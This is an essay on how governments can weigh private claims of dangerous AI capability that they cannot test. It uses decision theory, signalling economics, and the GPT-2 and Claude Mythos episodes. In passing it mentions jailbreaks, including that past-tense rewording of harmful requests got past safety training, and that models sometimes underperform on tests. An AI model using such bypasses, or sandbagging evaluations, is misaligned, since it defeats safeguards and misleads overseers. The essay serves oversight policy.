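# How governments can decide on claims of dangerous AI capability they cannot assess

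## When a company reports a danger that officials cannot test

On June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two new AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after officials learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The developer, Anthropic, could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone, and the government lifted the order on June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

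Someone will probably again tell government officials in private that an AI system can do something dangerous. The officials may lack the access and skill to test the claim, or testing it may take three months when they have three weeks. They must still respond, because the system will be released if they do nothing. Health ministries have faced something similar with the first reports of a new virus, and finance ministries with a bank whose directors say on Friday that it will fail on Monday. Much of the thinking about how to decide in such cases comes from those fields and from decision theory, and most of it predates current AI systems.

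A *capability claim* is a statement that an AI system can do a given dangerous thing, or that its safeguards fail to prevent it. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse or screening requests with a smaller model. A *jailbreak* is a technique for getting around them. Claims about raw capability and claims about safeguards usually need different evidence. Showing that a model can write working attack code requires running it with its safeguards off, which usually only the developer can do. An outsider needs little more than an account and some ingenuity to show that the safeguards fail.

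A *private disclosure* is a capability claim that someone makes to a government before, or instead of, publishing it. The *discloser* may be the developer, a rival, a customer, a researcher or an employee. In April 2026, Anthropic briefed senior US officials on its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to release to the public, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. In June, Amazon's chief executive was among the technology leaders who took their worries about Anthropic's models to the administration, according to one unnamed source in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026).

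A company has good reason to report a dangerous capability to officials before making it public. According to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for a US reporting system that draws on interviews with 66 experts, countermeasures can work when hostile actors either do not yet know that the capability exists or cannot get hold of a system that has it. Publication would tell them about it. But secrecy also prevents academics, rival laboratories and journalists from scrutinising the claim, which leaves officials to assess it alone.

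### Why officials cannot assess the claim

Officials often cannot get access to the system. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that leading developers keep models more capable than any they sell. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators have no independent way to learn what these internal models are, what they can do or how staff use them. The law can make the problem circular, because regulators may have no power to demand the facts that would bring a company under a statute, such as how much computing power it used in training, until the statute applies.

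Access may not be enough either if nobody in the ministry has the skill to use it. A nuclear inspector can count centrifuges and measure isotope ratios. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that no equivalent exists for the abilities of an AI model, so opening a company's files ends the secrecy but still leaves a gap between what the system can do and what its overseers can judge. Experts also struggle to judge these systems. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be afterwards. Models sometimes do worse on a test than they can do elsewhere, and researchers have got past safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense. An honest developer can therefore overestimate or underestimate how dangerous its own model is.

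Some governments have skilled testers. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, and Britain has its AI Security Institute. These testers are more likely to lack time than skill. A check for honest mistakes is fairly quick. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that a check that could also catch a company lying takes longer and costs more, because the auditors verify more for themselves. The joint review of Amazon's findings in June took about two weeks, too long for an official who has to answer by the end of the week.

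The evidence may also be secret. A company may withhold it as a trade secret, an intelligence service may classify it, or the disclosure may be a conversation that nobody writes down. Sometimes the test itself would be illegal. If a model seems able to design an illegal drug, the sure way to find out is to make the drug. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* lists this kind of legal exposure among the reasons people who find dangerous capabilities keep quiet about them.

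### Three unknowns and two ways to be wrong

Officials who receive such a claim do not know whether it is true, how much harm would follow if it were, or whether the government could reduce that harm. A true claim may involve little harm, or harm that the government cannot reduce.

A claim can be true even if the danger is small. Anthropic accepted in June that Amazon's technique worked, but found that weaker models already on the market could spot the same software flaws. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, often miss important capabilities, and their scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would assume that a jailbreak works and score how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds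 of attack it opens up, how much effort it demands and how easily others could find it.

A claim can also be true and serious but leave the government with no useful response. If other companies are weeks away from the same capability, or a copy of the model has already leaked, holding back one release achieves very little. It may even hurt the people it should protect, because allied defenders need the same abilities that justify the restriction, such as finding software flaws automatically. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) makes this point to the countries where the leading developers are based.

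Officials need to test the model only to find out whether the company's claim is true. They can know other things that bear on their decision without a test. Health officials know better than any AI developer what a week without computers would do to a hospital, and intelligence services may have a fair idea of how close foreign laboratories are to the same capability.

Acting on a claim that proves overstated is a *false alarm*, and failing to act on one that proves true is a *missed warning*. An overstated claim made in good faith will seldom be pure invention. More likely, the model does something like what the company described, but less well or only in expert hands. Bengio and colleagues call the choice between risking one error and risking the other the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt useless or harmful measures, but waiting for firm evidence leaves the public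 exposed in the meantime. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) starts from the same dilemma and adds that methods of testing models are still ad hoc, which suggests that firm evidence may be slow to arrive.

Whether it is worse to act too early or too late depends on the danger. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that where harm spreads quickly from one connected system to the next, the harm from delay multiplies while the harm from acting early only adds up, so waiting can be worse by orders of magnitude. It proposes that regulators act on interim results from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) before the final ones are ready. The argument applies only to harms that compound, and the paper leaves it to future work to show which settings qualify. An attack tool that works on software shared by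 hundreds of hospitals might qualify, but a model that gives bad tax advice would not.

False alarms are easy to undercount. Nobody sees what an unreleased model would have done, and the people it would have helped do not know who they are, so an unnecessary ban can look prudent for years. Rules do not always correct for this. Fourie (2025) points out in *Deciding How to Respond* that the European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk but has no mechanism for also assessing their benefits to society.

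### A worked example

A developer tells a ministry that a model due for release in four weeks would let unskilled attackers break into hospitals and power grids. The ministry cannot test whether this claim is true or overstated. It can choose *Allow* (full release), *Restrict* (release to vetted users only) or *Block* (no release).

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* contains a similar invented story that ends better. Partway through training, a company finds that its model can break into critical infrastructure, and it reports the finding. A federal agency verifies the result, and other agencies use the model to find and fix weak points. When an adversary builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little. The steps after the report depend on the agency's check, and the ministry in the worked example has no agency that can do one.

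The losses are as follows.

| | Claim true | Claim overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 100 | 0 |
| Restrict | 30 | 5 |
| Block | 10 | 25 |

These figures are fictional. They are points on a scale where 0 is a harmless model released on time and 100 is the damage from releasing a truly dangerous one to everybody. Only the proportions matter, so doubling every number would not change any comparison. Combining deaths, money and public trust into one number is a large simplification, but the reasoning behind each figure is fairly ordinary.

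In the column where the claim is true, Allow has a loss of 100 because anyone with an account can attack before hospitals and grid operators have repaired anything. Restrict has a loss of 30. Vetted firms get a head start on repairs, much as the companies that Anthropic admitted to its Mythos programme did in April, but an account may be stolen, a vetted user may turn out to be a bad choice, and small hospitals will be late with their repairs. Even Block has a loss of 10 because others will build the same thing, and attackers will eventually get it.

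If the claim is overstated, Allow causes no loss. Restrict causes a loss of 5, because ordinary customers wait and somebody has to run the vetting, but the users with the most pressing needs still get the model. Block causes a loss of 25, because everyone goes without a useful product, including the security teams who would have used it for defence, and the developer loses its sales.

The 10 for Block when the claim is true is the figure most open to dispute. Someone who thinks that rivals will catch up within weeks, and that defenders badly need the head start, could reasonably make it 35. Block would then be worse than Restrict in both columns, and there would be no reason to choose it. The worked example keeps the 10, which assumes that rivals will take long enough to catch up for hospitals and grid operators to prevent much of the damage.

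### Probability, odds and expected loss

The table does not yet show how likely the claim is to be true. For a single claim about a single model, a probability is a degree of belief rather than a counted frequency, on a scale from 0 (certainly overstated) to 1 (certainly true). Odds express the same belief as the ratio of the chance that the claim is true to the chance that it is overstated. A probability of 20 percent is 20 to 80, or odds of 1 to 4. The probability equals the first number in the odds divided by the sum of both, so odds of 1 to 4 give 1 divided by 5, or 20 percent.

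The *expected loss* of an option is its loss in each state multiplied by the probability of that state, then summed. At 20 percent:

- Allow: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20
- Restrict: 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10
- Block: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 25 = 22

If a ministry received a hundred equally believable claims, twenty of them true, and chose Restrict every time, it would lose 30 points on each true claim and 5 on each of the other eighty. That comes to 1,000 points, or 10 per claim. The average would change a good deal if officials thought the claims more or less likely to be true.

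| Probability that the claim is true | Odds | Allow | Restrict | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 5 | 6.25 | 24.25 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 20 | 10 | 22 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 50 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 80 | 25 | 13 |

Compared with Allow, Restrict saves 70 points if the claim is true and wastes 5 if it is overstated. The two options are therefore equal when the odds that the claim is true are 5 to 70, or 1 to 14, which is a probability of about 7 percent. So a ministry can think a claim is very probably overstated and still find Restrict better on average. Compared with Restrict, Block saves 20 points if the claim is true and wastes 20 if it is overstated, so those two are equal at even odds.

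The other two unknowns affect the losses, and they can matter as much as the probability. Suppose a foreign laboratory is about to publish an equivalent model, so that Restrict would prevent very little and its loss if the claim is true would be 90 rather than 30. At the same 20 percent probability, Restrict's expected loss rises to 22, against 20 for Allow, so Allow becomes the better choice even though the ministry has learned nothing new about the developer's model. Restrict now has the lower expected loss only if the claim is more than one-third likely to be true.

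A ministry does not have to choose the option with the lowest expected loss. At 5 percent, Allow has a slightly lower expected loss than Restrict, 5 against 6.25, but that average combines a 19 in 20 chance that nothing happens with a 1 in 20 chance that attackers get into the hospitals. Many officials would accept the extra 1.25 to avoid that risk.

The calculation also needs a probability, and the parties may disagree about it. If the developer's safety team says 80 percent, a sceptical academic 5 and the ministry's own adviser 20, the calculation favours Block on the first estimate, Allow on the second and Restrict on the third. Analysts speak of *deep uncertainty* when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, such probabilities. Since the ministry cannot run the test, its estimate will depend heavily on its judgement of the developer and of the developer's reasons for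 coming forward.

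## How much weight to give a claim you cannot test

Officials who cannot test a developer's claim that its model is dangerous still know that the developer chose to make it. How much weight that deserves depends on how often developers would make the same claim if it were false. If a company calls every new model dangerous, hearing it again should not change officials' estimate of the danger.

In *Experts* (2001), an essay on how laypeople can choose between rival specialists, the philosopher Alvin Goldman weighs testimony by its *likelihood ratio*. This is the probability that an expert would hold a view if it were true, divided by the probability that the expert would hold it if it were false. The listener multiplies the earlier odds that the view is true by this ratio to get the new odds.

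Before the developer in the worked example came forward, officials thought there was a 5 percent chance that a model of this kind had the capability, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose a developer would make the claim 90 percent of the time if it were true and 19 percent of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 19, or about 4.7. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives 4.7 to 19, which is about 1 to 4, or a 20 percent chance.

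The same calculation can be shown with 1,000 models, of which 50 have the capability. Developers report it in 45 of those 50, but they also claim it for 180 of the 950 models that lack it. Only 45 of the roughly 225 claims, or 20 percent, are true. Most claims are false because so few models have the capability, even though developers make false claims about fewer than one in five of the models that lack it.

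The claim therefore makes Restrict, rather than Allow, the option with the lowest expected loss. The table shows how this result depends on the rate of false claims, assuming developers still report 90 percent of real capabilities.

| How often developers make the claim when it is untrue | Chance that this claim is true | Option with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | Restrict |
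| 19% | 20% | Restrict |
| 40% | 11% | Restrict |
| 66% | 7% | Allow and Restrict about equal |
| 90% | 5% | Allow |

If developers made false claims more than about 66 percent of the time, the chance would stay below 1 in 15 and the claim should not change the decision. Even if a developer made false claims only 5 percent of the time, its claim alone would not quite justify Block.

The officials' starting estimate matters as much as the developer's honesty. If they had started at 1 percent, the same claim would have raised their estimate to under 5 percent, and Allow would still be best. If they had started at 20 percent, perhaps because a rival had already shown something similar, the claim would have raised it to 54 percent, and Block would be best.

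AI developers have made too few claims of this kind for anyone to measure these rates, so officials have to estimate them from the developer's motives, what it offers in support and how its earlier claims turned out.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to keep quiet

A developer may exaggerate to get press coverage, or because investors like to hear that a company's technology is alarmingly powerful. It may also exaggerate because it wants regulation, since a rule that requires months of testing before release is a nuisance to a large company but may ruin a small rival. Its staff may also sincerely overestimate what they have built. All of these raise the rate of false claims, and a sincere mistake counts the same as a lie in the calculation.

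Other motives discourage companies from reporting. A report may delay a release while competitors sell theirs, and it creates a written record that the company knew of the danger, which a lawyer could use if someone were later harmed. These motives do not necessarily make the claims officials do receive less believable. If fear of delay halved the rates of both true and false claims, to 45 and 9.5 percent, officials would hear fewer claims, but the likelihood ratio would stay the same.

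A company gains when the government restricts a competitor's model, so its word alone deserves little weight. But a competitor that reports a jailbreak can often demonstrate it to officials, and its motives then matter much less. Customers may depend on the model they report and so stand to lose if it is restricted, though some also compete with the developer. Outside researchers get credit for a striking finding but lose standing if others cannot repeat it.

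Employees may have seen the internal tests, and they usually gain little from rules that favour their employer. Many would risk their jobs by speaking out. But an employee may know only one team's results, have a grievance, or have joined the company because of strong views about AI risk. An employee who says the company is exaggerating would be especially useful to officials, who otherwise hear mainly from people with reasons to raise the alarm.

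### What words alone can convey

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that anyone can make freely and nobody can check, but such statements can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes an employer who wants to put able workers in a demanding job and less able ones in an easier job. If a less able worker would hate the demanding job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and the employer cannot easily monitor performance, every worker claims to be able and the employer learns nothing.

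The interests of a developer and a ministry usually align only in part. Neither wants hospitals attacked, but the developer may want officials to be somewhat more or less worried than they should be. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that an informed party in this position can communicate only in broad categories, and that it can convey more information as the two sides' interests get closer.

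Suppose a model's danger is scored from 0 to 100, and officials initially think every score is equally likely. The developer knows the true score and wants officials to believe it is 10 points higher, but not much more, because they might then ban the model. If officials believed the developer's figure, the developer would add 10 points, and if they subtracted 10 to correct for this, it would add 20. So officials cannot rely on an exact score.

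Officials can rely on a developer's choice between two words. Suppose developers call a model "minor" if it scores below 30 out of 100 and "serious" if it scores above. Officials who understand this take "minor" to mean about 15 and "serious" to mean about 65, the middle of each range. Suppose also that each developer wants officials to believe its model scores 10 points higher than it does. A developer whose model scores 25 wants them to believe 35. "Serious" would overshoot that by 30 points and "minor" would fall short by only 20, so the developer says "minor". The dividing line is 30 because a developer whose model scores 30 wants officials to believe 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65.

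The dividing line above which a developer calls a danger "serious" is 50 minus twice the number of points by which it would like to exaggerate. If it would like to add 25 points or more, the line drops to zero, so every developer says "serious" and the word conveys no information. Officials should therefore not give an interested party's figures more weight because they are precise. If a company says that its model makes attackers 8.3 times more effective and nobody can check this, officials can probably conclude only that the company regards the danger as large.

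Officials could also ignore every claim, and developers would then have no reason to word their claims carefully. Farrell and Rabin point out that this outcome is always logically consistent, but they think it absurd when people share a language and some interests. People normally start with what the words mean and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

### What silence can convey

According to a well-known argument, companies will disclose everything even if no law requires it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller may say as little as he likes but cannot lie. If he says nothing, buyers assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they assume exactly six, so he may as well state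 the true number.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who chooses what to tell a buyer, and suggests that such models could also describe a regulated firm and its regulator. Buyers assume the worst about whatever the salesman leaves out, so he leaves nothing out. Economists call this *unravelling*. If it worked for AI, the developer of the safest model would prove that it was safe, then the developer of the next safest would do the same, and eventually officials could treat silence as an admission of danger.

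Unravelling requires several things that a ministry facing a capability claim does not have:

- **A way to check.** Grossman's diamond buyer can weigh the stone afterwards and return it if the seller lied about its weight. The ministry cannot test the model, and a refund would be little use to a hospital that attackers had already shut down.
- **Knowledge of what the developer knows.** Milgrom's buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. A developer may say nothing because it has not run the test, or because its tests missed the capability.
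- **A known direction of bias.** Every apple seller wants buyers to believe in more apples. A developer may want investors to think its model powerful and regulators to think it harmless. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes how firms may prefer to say nothing when they are unsure what their audience wants to hear.
- **Free disclosure.** Detailed test results may give attackers a method or competitors a trade secret.

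Silence is still some evidence that a developer lacks a dangerous capability. In the worked example, a developer with a dangerous model stays quiet 10 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for a developer without one. If officials hear nothing, the chance that the developer has such a model drops from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent. If fear of delay halved both reporting rates, it would drop only to about 3 percent. So a government that makes reporting unpleasant can take less reassurance from silence, and its treatment of one developer that reports may affect whether the next comes forward.

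*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and checkable disclosure as two ends of a range, and officials can move a claim towards the checkable end. They may be unable to test whether a model can break into a power grid, but they can ask for ten of the software flaws it found and send them to the companies that wrote the software. They can also ask for dated test records and the names of the staff who ran the tests. If the developer could easily supply these and refuses, some of Milgrom's scepticism is justified.

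### Signals that cost something

A developer can also make a claim more believable by doing something that would be too expensive if the claim were false. Economists call this a *costly signal*. The total cost matters less than the extra cost to a developer who is exaggerating. Kartik, in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, distinguishes signals that cost some senders more than others from "burning money", which costs every sender the same. A lavish safety conference is closer to burning money, since any rich company can hold one.

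The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Some of the signals it describes are public commitments that would embarrass a company if it broke them. Others involve ongoing costs, such as sustained checks on an AI system. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) adds a useful test, "fakeability", or how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for.

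A ministry could ask the developer to let government testers examine the model in two months and publish what they find. An honest developer would lose little by agreeing, while one that knew it was exaggerating would expect the results to expose it. A developer that was sincerely mistaken would also agree, so agreement is better evidence of good faith than of a correct claim.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

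Goldman lists five things a layperson can use to judge experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments by people qualified to judge them, their interests and biases, and their track records. He had in mind someone choosing between two experts who disagree, but a ministry that receives a private disclosure often hears from only one.

**Arguments.** Officials will usually be unable to follow the technical evidence. Goldman suggests they can still learn from watching a debate, because an expert who answers every objection while the opponent answers none probably knows more. The ministry therefore needs someone to argue against the company, and could bring in a sceptical specialist under a confidentiality agreement. Quick, polished answers are weaker evidence of expertise, since a company can coach its staff.

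**Agreement.** A second expert's agreement adds no evidence if he would be just as likely to agree if the first expert were wrong. Goldman shows that the likelihood ratio then stays the same, however many such experts agree. Suppose a second developer makes the same claim about the model in the worked example. If it ran its own tests, and its claims are as reliable as the first developer's, the chance that the claim is true rises from 20 to 54 percent, and Block becomes the best option. If it read the first developer's report and believed it, the chance stays at 20 percent. Agreement from an expert who examined the first one's reasons and tried hard to refute them should get a weight in between.

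**Assessments by others.** Even if CAISI has no time to test the model, its staff may know whether the company's earlier evaluations were competent. Their opinion would be evidence of the company's skill, but not of whether it is being candid.

A claim deserves less weight if the person making it benefits from being believed. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those that drug companies paid for. Bad news from a drug company about its own drug would therefore deserve attention because it is rare. A developer's warning that its own model is dangerous is comparable only if the developer does not benefit from the alarm. Goldman also warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to attract funding, which is harder for a novice to spot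 because the other experts share the bias. Security companies and AI safety researchers both have some interest in AI being dangerous.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence available to a novice. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether an eclipse would be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check. Likewise, officials can check a claim that a model finds serious software flaws once software makers have confirmed and repaired the flaws. They can also ask how a company's earlier warnings turned out, and whether its earlier assurances that a model was safe proved correct. These records are short, though, and a company that was right about software flaws may be wrong about biology.

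Applying these tests also takes some expertise. An official who knows nothing about the field may not realise that two laboratories relied on the same benchmark, or that a supposedly independent adviser used to work for the developer.

### GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write paragraphs of coherent text. In *Better language models and their implications*, the company said it would not release the full model because of worries about malicious uses, such as fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a version about 8 percent of the size instead. The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", though people tend to remember it that way. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model.

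In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019) reported the day after OpenAI's announcement that language researchers mostly thought GPT-2 was nothing special and suspected that the company wanted media attention. The AI researcher Mark Riedl called the announcement "a win-win-win for OpenAI" in a tweet that Packt Hub collected, arguing that holding the model back made it seem more impressive, stopped others from replicating the work and let the company talk about saving the world. People in AI policy were much more positive, according to a CSET review of 2019.

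OpenAI then released the model in stages, with larger versions in May and August and the full one in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the process, explains that the gaps between stages left time to study risks and benefits. Selected partners studied the larger versions before the public got them. One group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. In a Cornell survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not see every threat.

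The claim about what GPT-2 could do was true, and several outsiders reproduced the model in whole or in part during the year. The feared harm did not visibly follow. That may be partly because OpenAI held the model back, but others had released larger models by the time it published the full one, which limits how much harm the delay could have prevented. An official who had treated the February announcement as one claim would have had trouble judging it, because it was accurate about the capability but, as far as anyone could tell by November, too pessimistic about the damage.

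The reactions of other developers show how hard it is to count agreement. Conor Leahy, an independent researcher, said he had reproduced GPT-2 and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI, but he decided against it after talking to OpenAI and others, according to CSET. OpenAI recorded in August that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built a similar model, GROVER, and had not released its large versions either. These developers had their own models to examine, so they were not simply following OpenAI. But they made their decisions after OpenAI had made its case, so an official could not have counted them as fully independent.

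### When withholding a product is marketing

Critics repeated Riedl's objection in 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview. Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, accused the company of playing the media and compared the episode to GPT-2. Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, complained that outsiders could not tell how much better the model was because Anthropic had kept it private. But The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* pointed out that this time there was evidence: thousands of software flaws. Dario Amodei, Daniella Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2, later helped found Anthropic.

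The critics are right that withholding a model proves little by itself. It is a credible signal only if the company gives up something it could otherwise have had. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2 in 2019, so it lost no sales, and the main consequence was anger among academics who wanted to replicate the work. A company also gives up little if its model is unfinished or too expensive to run for ordinary customers. It gives up much more if the model is ready, customers are waiting and a competitor will take them.

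Suppose the developer in the worked example also offers to postpone its release. If developers with true claims would make this offer 60 percent of the time and those with overstated claims would make it 20 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the chance that the claim is true rises from 20 to about 43 percent. If the publicity is so valuable that developers with overstated claims would make the offer 50 percent of the time, the ratio is 1.2 and the chance rises to about 23 percent. The Restrict option has the lowest expected loss in both cases.

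The marketing motive therefore makes the offer less informative, but it is not evidence that the model is safe. The chance would fall below 20 percent only if developers with overstated claims were more likely to postpone than those with true ones. That could happen if a company with a weak model wanted an excuse not to show it, so officials should ask whether the model was ready for release.

A developer that makes a claim only to officials is less likely to be seeking publicity than one that announces it publicly, because a private claim gets no press coverage unless it leaks. The developer may still want a rule that would hurt its rivals, or a reputation in government for being responsible. Officials can look at what it asks for, since a company that asks for help in warning hospitals is easier to believe than one that brings a draft licensing law.

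## Choosing without agreed probabilities

In the worked example, the developer's safety team, the ministry's adviser and the sceptical academic put the chance that the claim is true at 80, 20 and 5 percent respectively, and each estimate favours a different option. If nobody can show who is right, the ministry has to choose without an agreed probability.

### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

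A gambler at a roulette wheel faces *risk*. She does not know where the ball will land, but she knows the probability of every slot. The economist Frank Knight used *uncertainty* for situations where nobody can measure the probabilities, such as a business venture unlike any before it.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg used the word *ambiguity* for cases where people know something about the probabilities, but too little to determine them. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) retell one of his examples in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". Both choices avoid the bet with unknown odds, but no estimate of the number of blue balls fits both. Preferring red suggests an estimate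 below 30. Preferring "not red" suggests an estimate above 30, because "not red" wins on exactly 60 balls and "not blue" wins on 90 minus the number of blue ones.

*Deep uncertainty* is broader. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, define it as a situation where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of these:

- the model, meaning how the main forces at work affect one another
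- the probabilities of the important variables
- how to value the possible outcomes

The definition comes from work on policy over decades, but it also fits a ministry with four weeks to decide. Its advisers may disagree about whether a model that breaks into test networks could also break into a working hospital, which is a dispute about the first item in the definition. They disagree about the probability that the claim is true. They may also disagree about how many lost sales are as bad as one closed emergency department. Knight's and Ellsberg's terms cover only the dispute about probabilities, as do the four rules below, which take the losses in the table as given.

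### Four rules applied to one table

| Figure that the rule compares | Allow | Restrict | Block | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss | 100 | 30 | 25 | Block |
| Largest regret | 90 | 20 | 25 | Restrict |
| Expected loss at 20% | 20 | 10 | 22 | Restrict |
| Highest expected loss between 5% and 40% | 40 | 15 | 24.25 | Restrict |

**Worst-case loss.** The statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The ministry could lose up to 100 points with Allow, 30 with Restrict and 25 with Block, so it would choose Block. The margin is small, and it compares Restrict's loss if the claim is true with Block's loss if the claim is overstated.

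Because the rule uses no probabilities, evidence about whether a claim is true cannot change the decision. The ministry would choose Block whether the claim had a 1 percent or a 99 percent chance of being true, regardless of what it had learned about the developer's motives and track record. Choosing Block every time would lose 2,200 points over the hundred claims imagined earlier, twenty of them true, compared with 1,000 for Restrict.

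**Largest regret.** Regret is the loss from an option minus the loss from the best option in that state. If the claim is true, the best option is Block, with a loss of 10. If it is overstated, the best option is Allow, with a loss of 0. Subtracting each of these losses from every entry in its column gives the regrets.

| | Claim true | Claim overstated | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90 | 0 | 90 |
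| Restrict | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Block | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The rule, from the statistician Leonard Savage, is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is Restrict. The economist Charles Manski has long recommended it for public policy. Manski (2025) argues in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that a choice with small maximum regret is close to the best one in every state, whereas Wald's rule compares only the options' worst outcomes, even if no option would have done much better in those states. But Savage's rule also ignores evidence about the claim, so the ministry would choose Restrict even if the claim had only one chance in a thousand of being true.

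The Wald and Savage rules disagree here because the table gives Restrict a loss of 30 if the claim is true. Both rules would favour Restrict if that loss were below 25, and Block if it were above 35. The loss depends on how reliably the ministry can vet users and how quickly hospitals can repair their systems, and officials can investigate both without examining the model.

The **expected loss** rule picks Allow below the 1 in 15 probability worked out earlier, Restrict from there up to one half, and Block above that, so the ministry does not need an exact number. Advisers who say 10 percent and 45 percent disagree a great deal, but both should recommend Restrict. The academic's 5 percent leads to Allow and the safety team's 80 percent leads to Block, so their disagreement does matter.

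**A range of probabilities.** Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 for people who can narrow a probability down to a range. The decision-maker finds each option's highest expected loss within the range, then chooses the option with the lowest of these. Suppose the ministry thinks the chance is between 5 and 40 percent. Allow and Restrict do worst at 40 percent, with expected losses of 40 and 15. Block does worst at 5 percent, with an expected loss of 24.25. The ministry would choose Restrict.

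This rule is the same as expected loss when the range is a single number, and the same as Wald's rule when the range runs from 0 to 100 percent. The ministry can therefore use whatever evidence it has, but the choice depends heavily on the ends of the range. With 5 percent at the bottom, Block becomes the choice once the top passes 77 percent. If officials included all three of their advisers' estimates, the range would run from 5 to 80 percent, and Block would be chosen because its highest expected loss is 24.25, compared with 25 for Restrict. The developer could then get its preferred result by giving a high enough estimate. A ministry that uses this rule should ask each party to justify its estimate before letting that estimate widen the range.

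A stricter test is to prefer one option to another only if it is at least as good at every probability in the range. The test comes from the economist Truman Bewley, and *Objective and Subjective Rationality* presents it alongside Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. Restrict is better than Block at every probability from 5 to 40 percent, so the ministry can drop Block. But Allow is better than Restrict at 5 percent and worse at 40, so the test does not rank them. If the bottom of the range rose from 5 to 7 percent, the test would favour Restrict.

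In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Lara Buchak distinguishes two reasons for giving extra weight to bad outcomes. Officials may lack a reliable probability, or they may think worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the probabilities are exact. If CAISI finished its tests and put the chance at exactly 20 percent, officials with only the first reason should go by expected loss and choose Restrict, while those with the second might still choose Block. Buchak thinks the second reason is a better foundation for precaution.

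### Does every choice imply a probability?

Savage described the regret rule in 1951. Three years later he published the best-known argument that nobody should need it. It starts from conditions that a sensible person's choices should meet:

1. *Completeness.* She can compare any two options, and her comparisons never go round in a circle.
2. *The sure-thing principle.* If two options have the same outcome in some state, that state makes no difference to the choice between them.
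3. Several further conditions, such as that an outcome is equally bad whichever state it occurs in.

Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet all the conditions behaves as if she had one definite probability for each state and chose the option with the best expected result. He derived these probabilities from the pattern of her choices, without assuming that she had them in mind. Gilboa and colleagues, who reject the conclusion in some cases, report that many people consider his theorem unmatched in elegance and depth among mathematical results in the social sciences.

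People who reason this way, called Bayesians, would say the ministry cannot avoid assuming a probability. If it chooses Restrict, it is acting as though the chance were between 7 and 50 percent. It may as well write that range down so that others can challenge it.

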